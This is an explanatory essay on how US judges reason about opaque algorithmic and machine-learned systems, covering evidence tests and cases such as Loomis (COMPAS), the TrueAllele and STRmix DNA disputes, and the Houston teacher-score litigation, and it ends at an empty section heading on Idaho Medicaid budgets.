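# How judges reason about machine-learned systems they cannot inspect

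## What a court can and cannot see

Courts now decide many kinds of cases about machine-learned systems, programs whose behavior comes from patterns in data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. These programs screen job applicants, choose what people see online, read medical scans and answer questions. When a dispute over one reaches court, often neither the judge nor the person affected can follow how the program got from its input to its output. This is usually called opacity, and courts had to deal with it before neural networks were common.

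The best-known dispute of this kind began when police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in February 2013 in connection with a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a stolen vehicle. Before sentencing him, the court ordered a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate, from one to ten, how likely the person is to commit further crimes. Loomis and his lawyer could read the scores but could not examine how the program had produced them, because the company behind COMPAS treats its formula as a trade secret. The judge cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in justifying a six-year prison sentence. *Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) opens its study of opacity with this case, then distinguishes three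 reasons why a program may be hard to understand.

### Three sources of opacity

Trade secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity. A company may keep a program's workings secret to protect its investment, and then even experts outside the company cannot understand it. A judge can remove this opacity by ordering the company to hand over its source code (the program as its programmers wrote it), and can limit access to the other side's lawyers and experts. Judges do not always use this power. *Deconstructing Design Decisions* (Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, 2024) points to courts in Arizona and Florida that refused to order disclosure of the code in breath-test machines because the defendants had not shown that they needed it or that it mattered enough to their cases.

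Other programs are opaque only to people without the right training. A judge may not understand a large program that many engineers have added to over the years, but a specialist with time and access could explain it. An order to disclose does little on its own, since the judge would not understand a few hundred thousand lines of code. An expert witness can help, and courts have long relied on them in cases about medicine or engineering.

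Selbst and colleagues think the trouble is partly habit. Engineers build complex systems by closing off each part, so that its users need to know only what goes in and what comes out. Over time everyone else, including judges, gets used to the finished object and forgets that its designers could have made different choices. Many judges also doubt that they have the tools to question a technical design.

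Machine learning adds an opacity that neither remedy removes. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, layers of simple computing units pass numbers to one another, and each connection has a weight that sets how much one unit affects the next. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these weights by adjusting them repeatedly to improve the model's predictions. *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Deeks, 2019) explains that it is often unclear how such a system reaches its predictions, because it sets its own parameters. The source code covers the training procedure and the arithmetic, but the behavior depends on the weights. A company can therefore obey every order, deliver the code, the weights and the training data, and still be unable to say why the system rejected one applicant and accepted another.

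A court order can still be useful when a system's decisions can't be explained, because much else about the system can be known. Deeks lists what a developer can describe without examining the model's internals: what its creators intended, what type of model they chose, which settings they fixed before training, what the training data contained, how the model performed on new data, and how they tested for unwanted properties. An auditor can also search the system's past outputs for signs of error or bias. A judge can learn from this evidence how the system behaves and how often it is wrong, but not why it treated the person in court as it did.

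Some researchers go further and try to reconstruct a model's reasoning, while others build models simple enough to read from the start. Deeks notes that readable models tend to predict less accurately, but she also cites Duke University researchers who found their readable models for predicting reoffending just as accurate as opaque ones.

The system a company produces in court may no longer be the one that caused the dispute. Baker and Hobart (2025) report in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the scientific manual for US federal judges, that by some accounts Google adjusts its search algorithm 500 to 600 times a year. A disclosure order has to name a version, and it helps only if the company has kept that version.

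How much this matters depends on the kind of decision. Chesterman observes that medicine accepts drugs on the strength of clinical trials even when nobody is sure how they work, because patients as a group do better with them. Judicial decisions get their authority from reasons, which the parties expect to concern their own case and which a higher court checks for errors. Much of the disagreement among judges comes from whether they think of an AI system as more like a drug or a judicial decision.

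Several of the leading precedents concern software simpler than neural networks. COMPAS is a scoring tool, TrueAllele is a statistical program that interprets mixed DNA samples, and the Houston teacher scores came from a statistical model of pupils' test results. A specialist with full access could in principle have explained what each one did. Baker and Hobart caution that not all criminal risk assessments use machine learning, and they advise courts to examine each AI system on its own facts instead of relying on precedent alone. When judges decided whether a person needed, or had a right to, the inner workings of such a program, disclosure could have supplied the missing information. Nearly every precedent in the field leaves open whether the same reasoning applies to a system that disclosure would not explain.

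### What the injured side has to prove

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read scans, and the system misses a patient's tumor. The patient can sue the company that built the system (its developer), the hospital that used it (its deployer), or both. The two most likely grounds are negligence and product liability.

Negligence is carelessness that the law holds someone responsible for. The patient has to prove four elements. The defendant must have owed the patient a duty of care, which is the legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others, and must have breached it by doing less than a reasonable hospital or company would have done. The breach must have caused the injury, and the injury must be real, since a risk that never did damage does not support a claim. Foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated this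 kind of harm, affects duty, breach and causation in ways that differ from state to state.

Negligence is always the carelessness of people, not of the system they use. A hospital can be negligent in choosing a scan-reading system, in failing to test it or in letting nobody check its results. A patient may be able to prove some of this without knowing how the model works internally. Causation is harder to prove, because the hospital can argue that a more careful one would have got the same wrong result.

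Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product pays for the injuries the defect causes, even if it took every reasonable precaution. The patient has to prove that the product was defective when it left the company's control and that the defect caused the injury. The defect may be in how one copy was made, in the warnings, or in the product's design. With machine-learned software, the issue is usually a design defect, since every copy is the same.

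States use different tests for whether a product's design is defective. Under one, the plaintiff has to show that a safer and feasible alternative design existed, which is hard to do without knowing how the developer built and tested the system. Under another, the jury decides whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, which it can do without inspecting the system. Selbst and colleagues name product liability as one of the few fields in which courts already ask freely what designers could have done instead. But judges disagree on whether software is a "product" under product liability law.

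In both kinds of suit, the patient has the burden of proving that each element is more likely true than not, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in a criminal case. This burden means that the patient loses if the claim depends on showing why the system missed the tumor and nobody can explain it.

A person can also challenge a government on due process grounds. The US Constitution forbids federal and state governments to take a person's life, liberty or property without fair procedure, which normally includes notice of the case against the person and a real chance to answer it. Loomis could invoke that right because a court had sentenced him, but a job applicant rejected by a private company's software cannot.

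### What the judge knows at each stage

A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what happened and why the law provides a remedy. At this point the patient knows little except that the system missed the tumor. The defendants commonly respond with a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case early. The judge then assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they would plausibly entitle the plaintiff to win. Nobody has yet testified or produced a document. If the judge lets the case go ahead, the ruling applies the law to assumed facts and does not establish that the system was defective, or even that it did what the plaintiff describes. Readers easily mistake such a ruling for a finding against the company.

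A dismissal establishes little about the machine. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026), a survey of federal opinions on AI, gives the example of *Force v. Facebook*, in which the plaintiffs blamed Facebook's recommendation algorithm for spreading content linked to terrorist attacks. Section 230, a 1996 statute, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what others post, and a federal appeals court held that it barred the claims. The judges never evaluated whether the algorithm had caused harm, because under their reading of the statute they didn't need to.

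If the case goes forward, discovery begins, and each side can demand documents, data and testimony from the other. For an opaque system this stage often matters most, because the company hands over its test results, internal warnings and logs for the first time. The parties exchange this material between themselves, often under a confidentiality order, and the judge reads only what they fight over or later file.

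After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling that the evidence leaves nothing for a trial to decide. The judge now has a record of reports, emails and sworn answers, and decides whether a reasonable jury could find for the party opposing the motion, without choosing between witnesses. Around the same time, the judge rules on admissibility, which is whether the jury may hear a piece of evidence. If the judge excludes the patient's only expert on causation, the patient can no longer prove an element of the claim and loses without a trial.

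Trial is the only stage at which someone decides what happened. A judge sitting without a jury gives written findings, but a jury need not explain its verdict, so a full trial about an AI system can end with no published reasoning about the facts. Appeal judges hear no witnesses and work from the trial court's record. They decide questions of law afresh but mostly defer to the trial court on questions of fact, so a point that nobody developed at trial usually stays undeveloped.

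### Two tests for scientific evidence

Few plaintiffs can prove much about an AI system without an expert, and US courts use two tests to decide which experts a jury may hear. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), another chapter of the judges' manual, traces the older test to *Frye v. United States* (1923). In that case, a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of lie-detector evidence because the method had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists. A judge who applies *Frye* can largely rely on whether experts in the relevant field accept the method. Some state courts, including New York's, still apply *Frye*.

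The Supreme Court replaced that test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit over whether the anti-nausea drug Bendectin had caused birth defects. Under Daubert the trial judge is a gatekeeper who must personally find it more likely than not that the expert's method is reliable and that the expert has applied it reliably. The Court offered five factors:

- whether anyone can test the method, or has tested it
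- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether standards control how people use it
- how far the relevant scientists accept it

None of the five Daubert factors is decisive, and judges may consider others. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that the majority was asking trial judges to become "amateur scientists".

Two later rulings clarified the test. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court upheld the exclusion of experts who had relied on studies that did not support their conclusion. It also held that appeals courts may overturn a trial judge's decision to admit or exclude an expert only for abuse of discretion. Two trial judges can therefore reach opposite results on similar evidence about the same software, and both rulings can stand. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to screen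 testimony to all experts, including engineers who testify from experience.

Federal courts apply all this through Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023) gives its current wording. The side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury or judge, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. According to the National Academies, the 2023 amendment also makes clear that judges should stop experts from claiming more than their methods can support.

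Neither Frye nor Daubert requires anyone to explain how a system reached its output. A method can win general acceptance, or show a low error rate, while its workings remain secret or unintelligible. The law of evidence is therefore more open to opaque systems than one might expect, but this makes the error rate especially important. Baker and Hobart warn that a test overstates a system's accuracy if the test data overlap with the training data, and that accuracy can fall after release as real inputs drift away from the training data.

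The Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence encourages judges to ask, among other things, whether people are using a model for the purpose its makers intended and whether whoever decides the facts understands its limits. It does not expect judges to become programmers. The Federal Judicial Center, which distributes the manual to federal judges, lists computer science and AI among the subjects new to the latest edition.

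### What written opinions show and leave out

The main evidence of how judges reason is the opinions they write. Yu and Hutson, with two colleagues at the University of Washington, searched GovInfo, the US government's public repository, for federal opinions containing the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". They ran the last search on April 25, 2026, and required the search term to appear in the first ten pages. The searches returned 727 opinions. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559 from 2006 to 2026.

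The team developed its categories from small random batches and then had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, sort the rest. To check the result, two people coded 50 opinions by hand. Agreement on the topic was 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Topic | Opinions | Share | A typical dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings | 217 | 39% | A litigant files papers that an AI wrote |
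| Intellectual property | 135 | 24% | Authors sue over the use of their books as training data |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15% | A seller makes false claims about what its AI can do |
| Data protection | 43 | 8% | An app records the geometry of users' faces without consent |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 7% | A railway relies on automated track checks and people sue for negligence |
| Justice and equity | 22 | 4% | An applicant says that hiring software is biased against older people |
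| Anti-competition | 18 | 3% | A platform allegedly uses AI to shut out rivals |

Most of the 217 opinions in the largest group deal with lawyers and litigants who used AI to write their filings, so the group has little to do with how AI systems treat people. The two groups closest to the question of who is responsible for a system's behavior, "harmful conduct" and "justice and equity", together contain 60 opinions, about one in nine overall. Even that overstates the number of relevant opinions, because the harmful-conduct group includes a company's complaint that others had used its AI service without paying.

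The opinions are also vague about the technology. In 136 of the 342 opinions outside the legal-proceedings group, about 40%, the judge never specifies what the AI was. The opinion in one patent dispute mentions "AI-enabled dash cameras" without describing them further. Another 44 opinions concern generative AI, 39 concern systems that predict or decide, and 23 concern recommendation and ranking algorithms. Readers often can't tell from an opinion whether the case involved a neural network or a table of rules.

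Yu and Hutson compared their counts with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and failures. Unfair discrimination and unequal performance across groups make up nearly 15% of the incidents, while only 4% of the opinions concern justice and equity. Another 26% of incidents are safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems, a category with no clear counterpart among the opinions. The researchers think this is because cases follow the causes of action in existing law. A near miss that injures nobody gives no one grounds to sue. A plaintiff who has to prove that a company meant to discriminate will struggle if the discrimination came from an opaque model.

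The survey acknowledges its limits. Its search would miss a judge who wrote "algorithm" or "automated decision system" throughout. It also leaves out state courts, so the 559 do not include the Wisconsin ruling on Loomis's appeal, probably the most cited of all. State trial judges hear most American injury suits and most criminal cases, and most of their rulings never appear in print.

Many other disputes never produce a judicial opinion. Arbitration clauses in terms of service send some of them to private arbitrators, and the parties settle many more, usually on confidential terms. A company that expects discovery to go badly has good reason to settle before a judge describes its system in public, so the cases with the most revealing evidence may be the least likely to produce an opinion.

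## Judges who accept tested outputs in place of inspection

Courts routinely accept measurements from instruments that nobody in the courtroom could build or explain. A gas chromatograph measures the alcohol in a driver's blood, an analyst testifies that the sample arrived intact and that the test followed the protocol, and the jury uses the result. Many judges see no reason to treat software differently. If people have tested a program on enough cases with known answers, they can count how often it was wrong, and that count is valid whether or not anyone has read the code. Chesterman calls this "output-based legitimacy".

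Critics sometimes underrate the argument for relying on tests. Testing can reveal more than reading code, since a reviewer reading 170,000 lines may miss a fault that a few hundred test samples would expose. For a neural network, whose code explains little of its behavior, testing may be the only practical check. The opposing party can also challenge a result without seeing inside the program, by cross-examining the person who ran it, putting the same data through a rival program, or asking for a run on samples it chooses.

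Excluding an opaque tool with a known error rate can leave a court relying on a person whose reasoning is also opaque and whose error rate is unknown. A human examiner who knows the rest of the evidence tends to read an ambiguous DNA sample against the suspect, and a judge who sentences by intuition has no published error rate. The argument for accepting tested software assumes, however, that somebody has done the right tests and that somebody in court has checked them.

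### Loomis and the COMPAS scores

Eric Loomis's COMPAS report gave him three high scores, for his risk of offending before trial, of offending again at all, and of offending violently. He challenged the use of the scores, and in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had to decide whether a judge may consider such scores when the defendant cannot learn how the program produced them.

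COMPAS compares a defendant with people who have similar histories, so its scores describe groups and do not estimate the chance that this particular person will reoffend. The state's corrections department warned its staff that, as a result, a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence even without ever having committed a violent offense.

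Loomis could see the three scores and 21 questions with the answers recorded for him, including that police had arrested him 12 times. He could not see how much each answer counted or how the program combined them. His expert, David Thompson, testified that a sentencing judge would not even know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

Loomis relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court found that a judge had violated due process by basing a death sentence partly on information the defense never saw. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, writing for the Wisconsin court, thought the comparison imperfect because Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the report. Loomis could correct the answers and argue from other facts that the scores were wrong. This deals with errors in the inputs but not in the formula, since a defendant can confirm that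 he has 12 arrests without knowing whether they should give him a score of eight or five.

To assess the formula, Bradley turned to validation studies, which test how often a system's outputs are right on cases with known answers. Their results conflicted, and nobody had completed one in Wisconsin. A New York study found COMPAS's recidivism scale satisfactory. Researchers in California reported in 2007 that they had no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 California study found COMPAS reliable, although the tool's violence scale missed the conventional standard for accuracy. ProPublica, a news organization, had just analyzed about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe, the developer, disputed that analysis.

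The majority did not try to settle any of this, and Bradley wrote in a footnote that the justices were "not in a position to evaluate" the reliability of the research. Loomis had also argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test for expert evidence, but the court did not address that argument because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. The court accepted tested outputs even though no judge at any level had examined the tests.

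Secrecy also kept Loomis and the state from proving how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it compared men only with men and women only with women. The court held that taking gender into account made the scores more accurate either way, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender in choosing the sentence.

The court allowed the use of COMPAS because the scores played only a supporting role. Judges may consider the scores when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, when setting the terms of supervision, and when deciding whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, though a score may not be the determining factor in that last decision. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must name other factors that independently support the sentence.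 Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote a concurrence to stress that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it.

The court then required every presentence report containing a COMPAS assessment to list these limits and to carry five cautions:

- the developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual
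- some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk
- the program uses a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and its users must keep monitoring and adjusting it
- its developer meant it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

The justices upheld Loomis's sentence of six years of confinement followed by five of supervision. The trial judge had said at a hearing after sentencing that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the scores, and the justices accepted his statement.

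### What a likelihood ratio measures

DNA software has a firmer scientific basis than COMPAS, because a laboratory can mix DNA from people it knows and check whether the program identifies them. Its output is a likelihood ratio, which compares two explanations of the same evidence:

LR = P(evidence if the suspect contributed) ÷ P(evidence if an unrelated person did)

Suppose a stain comes from one person and shows a genetic type that one person in 100 has. The suspect has that type. If he left the stain, the laboratory was bound to find that type, so the top number of the ratio is 1. If a stranger left it, the chance of finding that type was 1 in 100, so the bottom number is 0.01 and the ratio is 100.

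If 10,001 people could have left the stain, about 100 of the others share the suspect's type, so with no other evidence his chance of being the source is about 1 in 101, not 99%. The ratio measures how far a jury should shift its view from a starting point that depends on everything else in the case.

Mixtures are harder because the laboratory cannot tell directly which pieces of DNA belong to whom. The program tries many combinations of possible contributors and weights each by how well it would explain the measurements. If it gives the suspect's type at one location on the genome a weight of 60%, and 6% of the population has that type, the ratio at that location is 10. Ratios from independent locations multiply, so six such locations give a combined ratio of one million.

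Multiplying the ratios also magnifies small differences between programs. With a ratio of 10 at each of 15 locations, the product is a quadrillion. A program that calculates a ratio of 5 at each location would report about 30 billion from the same sample. Both numbers seem conclusive, which is one reason defendants want to know what assumptions produced them.

### Defendants who asked for the source code

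Martell Chubbs faced trial for the 1977 murder of a 17-year-old in Long Beach, California, and his lawyer said that DNA was the only evidence against him. One laboratory calculated that his profile would occur in about one in 10,000 African Americans. Prosecutors then sent the sample to Cybergenetics, which makes the TrueAllele software, and the company reported a match 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. The defense wanted the source code to see how the company had reached that figure.

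The trial judge ordered disclosure of the code and offered to restrict who could see it. When the prosecution still refused, the judge excluded the TrueAllele results. The California Court of Appeal reversed that order in *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually called *Chubbs*. The appeal judges held that a defendant who seeks a trade secret must first make a "particularized showing" that it is relevant and necessary to the defense. Chubbs's expert, Allan Jamieson, had declared that reading the code was the only satisfactory way to consider the analysis, but he had not explained how reading it would let him test the program's reliability.

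Mark Perlin, who created TrueAllele, told the court that his company disclosed its method and mathematical model, let opposing experts watch the program work, and was willing to run it on a limited set of defense data. On the papers before them, the judges were right to find these specifics more persuasive than Jamieson's general statement. But a defense expert who has never seen a program's code will struggle to say which part of it matters. The opinion also leaves unexplained the gap between 10,000 and 1.62 quintillion, which was the reason for the request.

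California courts may not cite *Chubbs* as precedent because it is unpublished, but they have since reached the same result. Justia's *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* (2018) reports that an appeal court denied a defendant both the code of STRmix, a competing program, and its developer's internal validation studies.

New York's highest court considered both the science and the code behind TrueAllele, a DNA-analysis program, in *People v Wakefield* (2022). A jury had convicted John Wakefield of strangling a man with a guitar amplifier cord. The state police laboratory disregarded signals below a set threshold, so it had usable data at only 4 of 15 locations for the back of the victim's collar and calculated a statistic of 1 in 1,088. TrueAllele used the faint signals too and calculated a ratio of 170 quintillion for the same collar. It also calculated a ratio of 5.88 billion for the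 cord, for which the laboratory could not calculate a statistic.

Chief Judge DiFiore, writing for the majority, applied the *Frye* test of general acceptance. She cited about 25 validation studies, approval by the state's forensic science commission, and the use of TrueAllele by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. Wakefield had called no witness at the hearing on the method. DiFiore considered his argument for disclosure to be outside the *Frye* test because it concerned whether the code worked as its programmers intended, rather than whether scientists accept the method.

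Wakefield also argued that the program was in effect a witness against him, so his Sixth Amendment right to confront witnesses entitled him to its code. The majority agreed that the TrueAllele report was testimony in the constitutional sense, but held that the witness was Perlin, who had testified and answered questions, because nobody can cross-examine source code. At trial, Wakefield's own expert accepted that Wakefield's DNA was on the collar and the cord but suggested that it had got there indirectly.

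Judge Rivera thought the trial court was wrong to admit the results, though she voted to uphold the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming. She compared the company to a student who points to the right equation and writes down an answer without showing any work. No one can check the program's answer the way a teacher could check the student's, because the true likelihood ratio for a crime-scene mixture can't be looked up, and a misplaced decimal point could decide whether the program includes someone.

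Courts usually take DiFiore's position. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) surveyed 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over access to TrueAllele's source code and found that courts declined to compel disclosure in 21. They did so under *Frye*, *Daubert* and state tests. The survey shows how judges tend to rule on TrueAllele, but it is weaker evidence that they are right, because the rulings rely on one another. In *State v. Pickett*, a 2021 decision that compelled disclosure, the New Jersey judges described the earlier rulings as a "house of cards" resting on the same evidence from the developer.

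### Gissantaner and the error rate

The most careful judicial defense of testing is the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021). Police in Michigan found a pistol in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. Gissantaner had a felony conviction, so possessing the gun would have been a crime. An analyst concluded that the skin cells on the gun came from three people, and STRmix attributed 68% of the DNA to one, 25% to another and 7% to the third. The 7% amounted to 49 picograms (trillionths of a gram), the DNA of eight or nine cells. Gissantaner's profile fitted this smallest contributor, with a likelihood ratio of 49 million.

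The Federal Judicial Center explains that the ratio compares a mixture of Gissantaner and two unknown people with a mixture of three unknown people. Judge Sutton, who wrote the opinion, was careful about its limits. The ratio cannot show whether Gissantaner held the gun or whether a few of his cells reached it through a handshake or a shared kitchen.

The trial judge had held hearings, appointed two experts and excluded the evidence. Sutton and his colleagues went through the *Daubert* factors and reversed. Laboratories can test STRmix on mixtures they have made themselves. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had addressed it, and over 45 American laboratories used it, including the FBI's. For the error rate, Sutton cited a study that compared mixtures with the DNA of 300,000 people known not to be in them. STRmix correctly excluded 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% were about 2,700 false inclusions,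 but most of those had low ratios, far below 49 million.

An average error rate is a poor guide to accuracy on an unusually difficult sample, and this was the trial judge's main concern. Sutton answered that the Michigan laboratory had tested mixtures in which the smallest contributor supplied as little as 3.2% of the DNA, and another in which the smallest contributor supplied only 10 picograms. But the laboratory had not provided the likelihood ratios and false-positive rates from those tests. Sutton treated this omission as a matter for cross-examination and noted that the trial judge had turned down the government's offer of more data.

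This is the weakest step in the opinion. The case for accepting a program without understanding it depends on knowing how often it errs, but the court admitted the evidence even though the laboratory that did the work had not provided the program's error rate for samples like this one. Jurors are not well placed to estimate that rate themselves.

Prosecutors can cite *Gissantaner* for the reliability of STRmix, but it is less useful for keeping code secret. Gissantaner's team could inspect the source code and run its own tests with different settings, and he did not complain on appeal about the team's access to the code. In *Chubbs* and *Wakefield*, by contrast, the judges accepted testing as a substitute for inspection.

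### Whose tests, and on whom

A validation study supports a system's use on cases like those in the study. COMPAS could predict well in New York and badly in Wisconsin if the two states police, charge and supervise people differently. Cen and colleagues add that a defendant who sees only his own answers, his scores and general studies of other populations cannot tell whether a high score reflects his own history, a pattern in his group or a mismatch between the test population and the local one. The Wisconsin justices recognized the mismatch but let judges use the scores with a warning.

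The DNA cases raise the same problem, except that the relevant "population" is a type of mixture. Some testimony in *Wakefield* suggested that TrueAllele might be less reliable on complex mixtures. DiFiore replied that most of Wakefield's samples were simple, with two contributors, one of them the known victim. That is a good answer, and it shows that a court relying on tests has to compare the tested samples with the sample in the case. The court also has to compare software versions. Cen and colleagues report that the version of TrueAllele used in *Pickett* was newer than every validation study the state cited.

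It is harder to assess whether validation studies are independent. The judges in *Pickett* counted 36 validation studies of TrueAllele and found that Cybergenetics or law enforcement bodies had conducted 35 of them. Perlin was an author of six of the seven peer-reviewed articles. In *Wakefield* the majority credited four studies to independent laboratories, but two of those came from the New York State Police, and Judge Rivera observed that the police had already invested time and money in adopting the program.

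Sutton replied in *Gissantaner* that peer review itself provides independence, because anonymous scientists check the methods and the data. He thought independent studies were helpful but not indispensable, and noted that people unconnected with the development of STRmix had done at least two of the studies on it. He also pointed out that private companies had produced many medical breakthroughs, including COVID-19 vaccines. But a vaccine maker has to submit its trial data to a regulator before it can sell anything, and no federal agency licenses forensic software that way. Peer reviewers usually read a manuscript without rerunning the program, and they never see the studies that a developer chose not to write up.

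A result can be correct even if its author has a stake in it, and rival programs offer a way to check. Cybergenetics (2022) lists the results of nine methods on the data from the Chubbs case. All nine results support the conclusion that Chubbs contributed DNA, and eight of the likelihood ratios are above four billion. The ratios range from 10,000 to 1.62 quintillion, with TrueAllele giving the highest and STRmix giving about 25 quadrillion. Two versions of one program, likeLTD, differ by a factor of more than 1,600.

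The slides are the company's own, so they are not neutral evidence either, but they suggest that rival testing can support the direction of the result while leaving its magnitude open. Often that uncertainty won't matter, because four billion is damning enough. It would matter at the low end, because in a city with 100,000 possible suspects, a ratio of 10,000 still leaves about ten others who would fit as well. No jury weighed any of this, because Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016 and was sentenced to seven years and eight months.

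### Whether warnings change what judges do

The Wisconsin court's compromise depends on judges reading the cautions and giving the scores less weight. Bradley wrote that the cautions would help judges decide how much weight a score deserves, but she cited no experiment showing that judges sentence differently after reading such warnings.

Loomis's own sentencing gives some reason to doubt that a warning is enough to limit how judges use risk scores. His presentence report already included a warning, marked as very important, that the scores should not determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the scores were factors in "determining the appropriate sentence". The judge then listed "the risk assessment tools" among his reasons for ruling out probation, which is hard to distinguish from using them to decide on prison.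 The Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that the judge had known about the warning and had given the scores little or no weight. Its main evidence was his own later statement that they had made no difference. He may well have been right, but he said it after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and nobody can check what sentence he would have given without the scores.

One case cannot show how judges in general respond to the cautions, which are hard to act on. A judge reads that the scores may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders, but not by how much. Ignoring a score of eight, treating it as a six or leaving it unchanged would all be consistent with the warning.

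The corrections department gave its staff a more concrete standard. It expected them to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the program does not take into account. Northpointe's guide to COMPAS recommended encouraging staff to use their professional judgment and override the score where appropriate. A court system could hold its judges to a similar rate. It could also add the cautions to a random half of presentence reports and compare the sentences of defendants with similar scores and records. If the sentences were similar in both groups, the cautions would be having no effect, and it would be hard to argue that they protect due process.

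Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority, but in addition to a printed notice she would have required each sentencing judge to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant. An appeal court could then review that reasoning. She cited research in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests had performed as well as COMPAS, and under her rule judges would have had to address such findings.

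Her proposal would be hard for trial judges to carry out, as her account of the appeal shows. The justices repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers. Northpointe offered to file a brief on the program's history and accuracy, but the court refused without giving a reason. Abrahamson wrote that "the court needed all the help it could get," and a trial judge with a full calendar and a one-page list of cautions would have less help than the justices did.

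## Judges who require that a person can check the system

Even if a validation study shows that a program is right 95% of the time, a person it got wrong needs a way to find that out. If she can't check the result, she can tell a hearing officer only that she disagrees with it, and the error stays because nobody else has much reason to look for it. A mistake in a formula also affects everyone the formula scores, unlike a clerk's mistake in a single file.

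American judges usually base this argument on due process. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court deciding what procedure the government owes someone weighs three things: what the person could lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much a further safeguard would help, and how much that safeguard would burden the government. Secrecy can increase the risk of a mistake because a hearing corrects errors only if someone can point them out.

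Another argument does not depend on errors. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that a government respects people as agents by giving them adequate reasons, so even an accurate prediction has a moral drawback if nobody can understand it. They accept that efficiency can outweigh this drawback, and they do not object to systems whose predictions a person can verify independently. Judges have mostly relied on the argument from error, so they have often required that a person be able to check a result but not that anyone be able to explain it.

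### Teacher scores in Houston

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test scores had grown compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the ratings with a program called EVAAS. The program divided each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted the results into five grades, with the lowest for anything under −2. For two years the pupils' results made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district also aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

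SAS kept its equations, code and decision rules secret from the teachers and the district, which never audited the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would get and still could not reproduce the scores. Even a proven mistake would have been hard to correct. The district told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results.

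The teachers' union sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) let the main due process claim proceed. The federal magistrate judge relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not retest their urine samples because the laboratory no longer had them. The controllers had received a description of the laboratory's methods and had cross-examined its director, but an appeals court held that they also needed a chance to test the samples themselves. The Houston judge thought the teachers were worse off in one respect, because chemists agree on how to find cocaine in urine, while the district admitted that researchers were still arguing over whether scores like these measure good teaching.

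The district replied that the Constitution does not entitle anyone to replicate a score to the last decimal point. The judge pointed out that EVAAS calculated scores to two decimal places and that a hundredth of a point could move a teacher into a different grade. He did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if a public agency can't give due process while using a secret formula, it should abandon the policy and the company can keep its secret.

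The right he recognized was narrow. By an "accurate" score he meant one that SAS had calculated correctly, from the right data, with working software. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether such a score measured their effectiveness, because their expert had conceded some correlation between the scores and a teacher's effect on test results, and the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". A district could therefore satisfy this ruling with a poor measure of teaching, provided that teachers could check that their scores were calculated correctly.

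The opinion came at summary judgment and did not decide the case for the teachers, and no trial followed. The district, which had already dropped its SAS contract in 2016, settled in October 2017. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the national union, the settlement effectively ended the use of such scores to dismiss Houston teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the judge's standard. The case ended without a finding on whether any teacher's score had been wrong.

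### Medicaid budgets in Idaho

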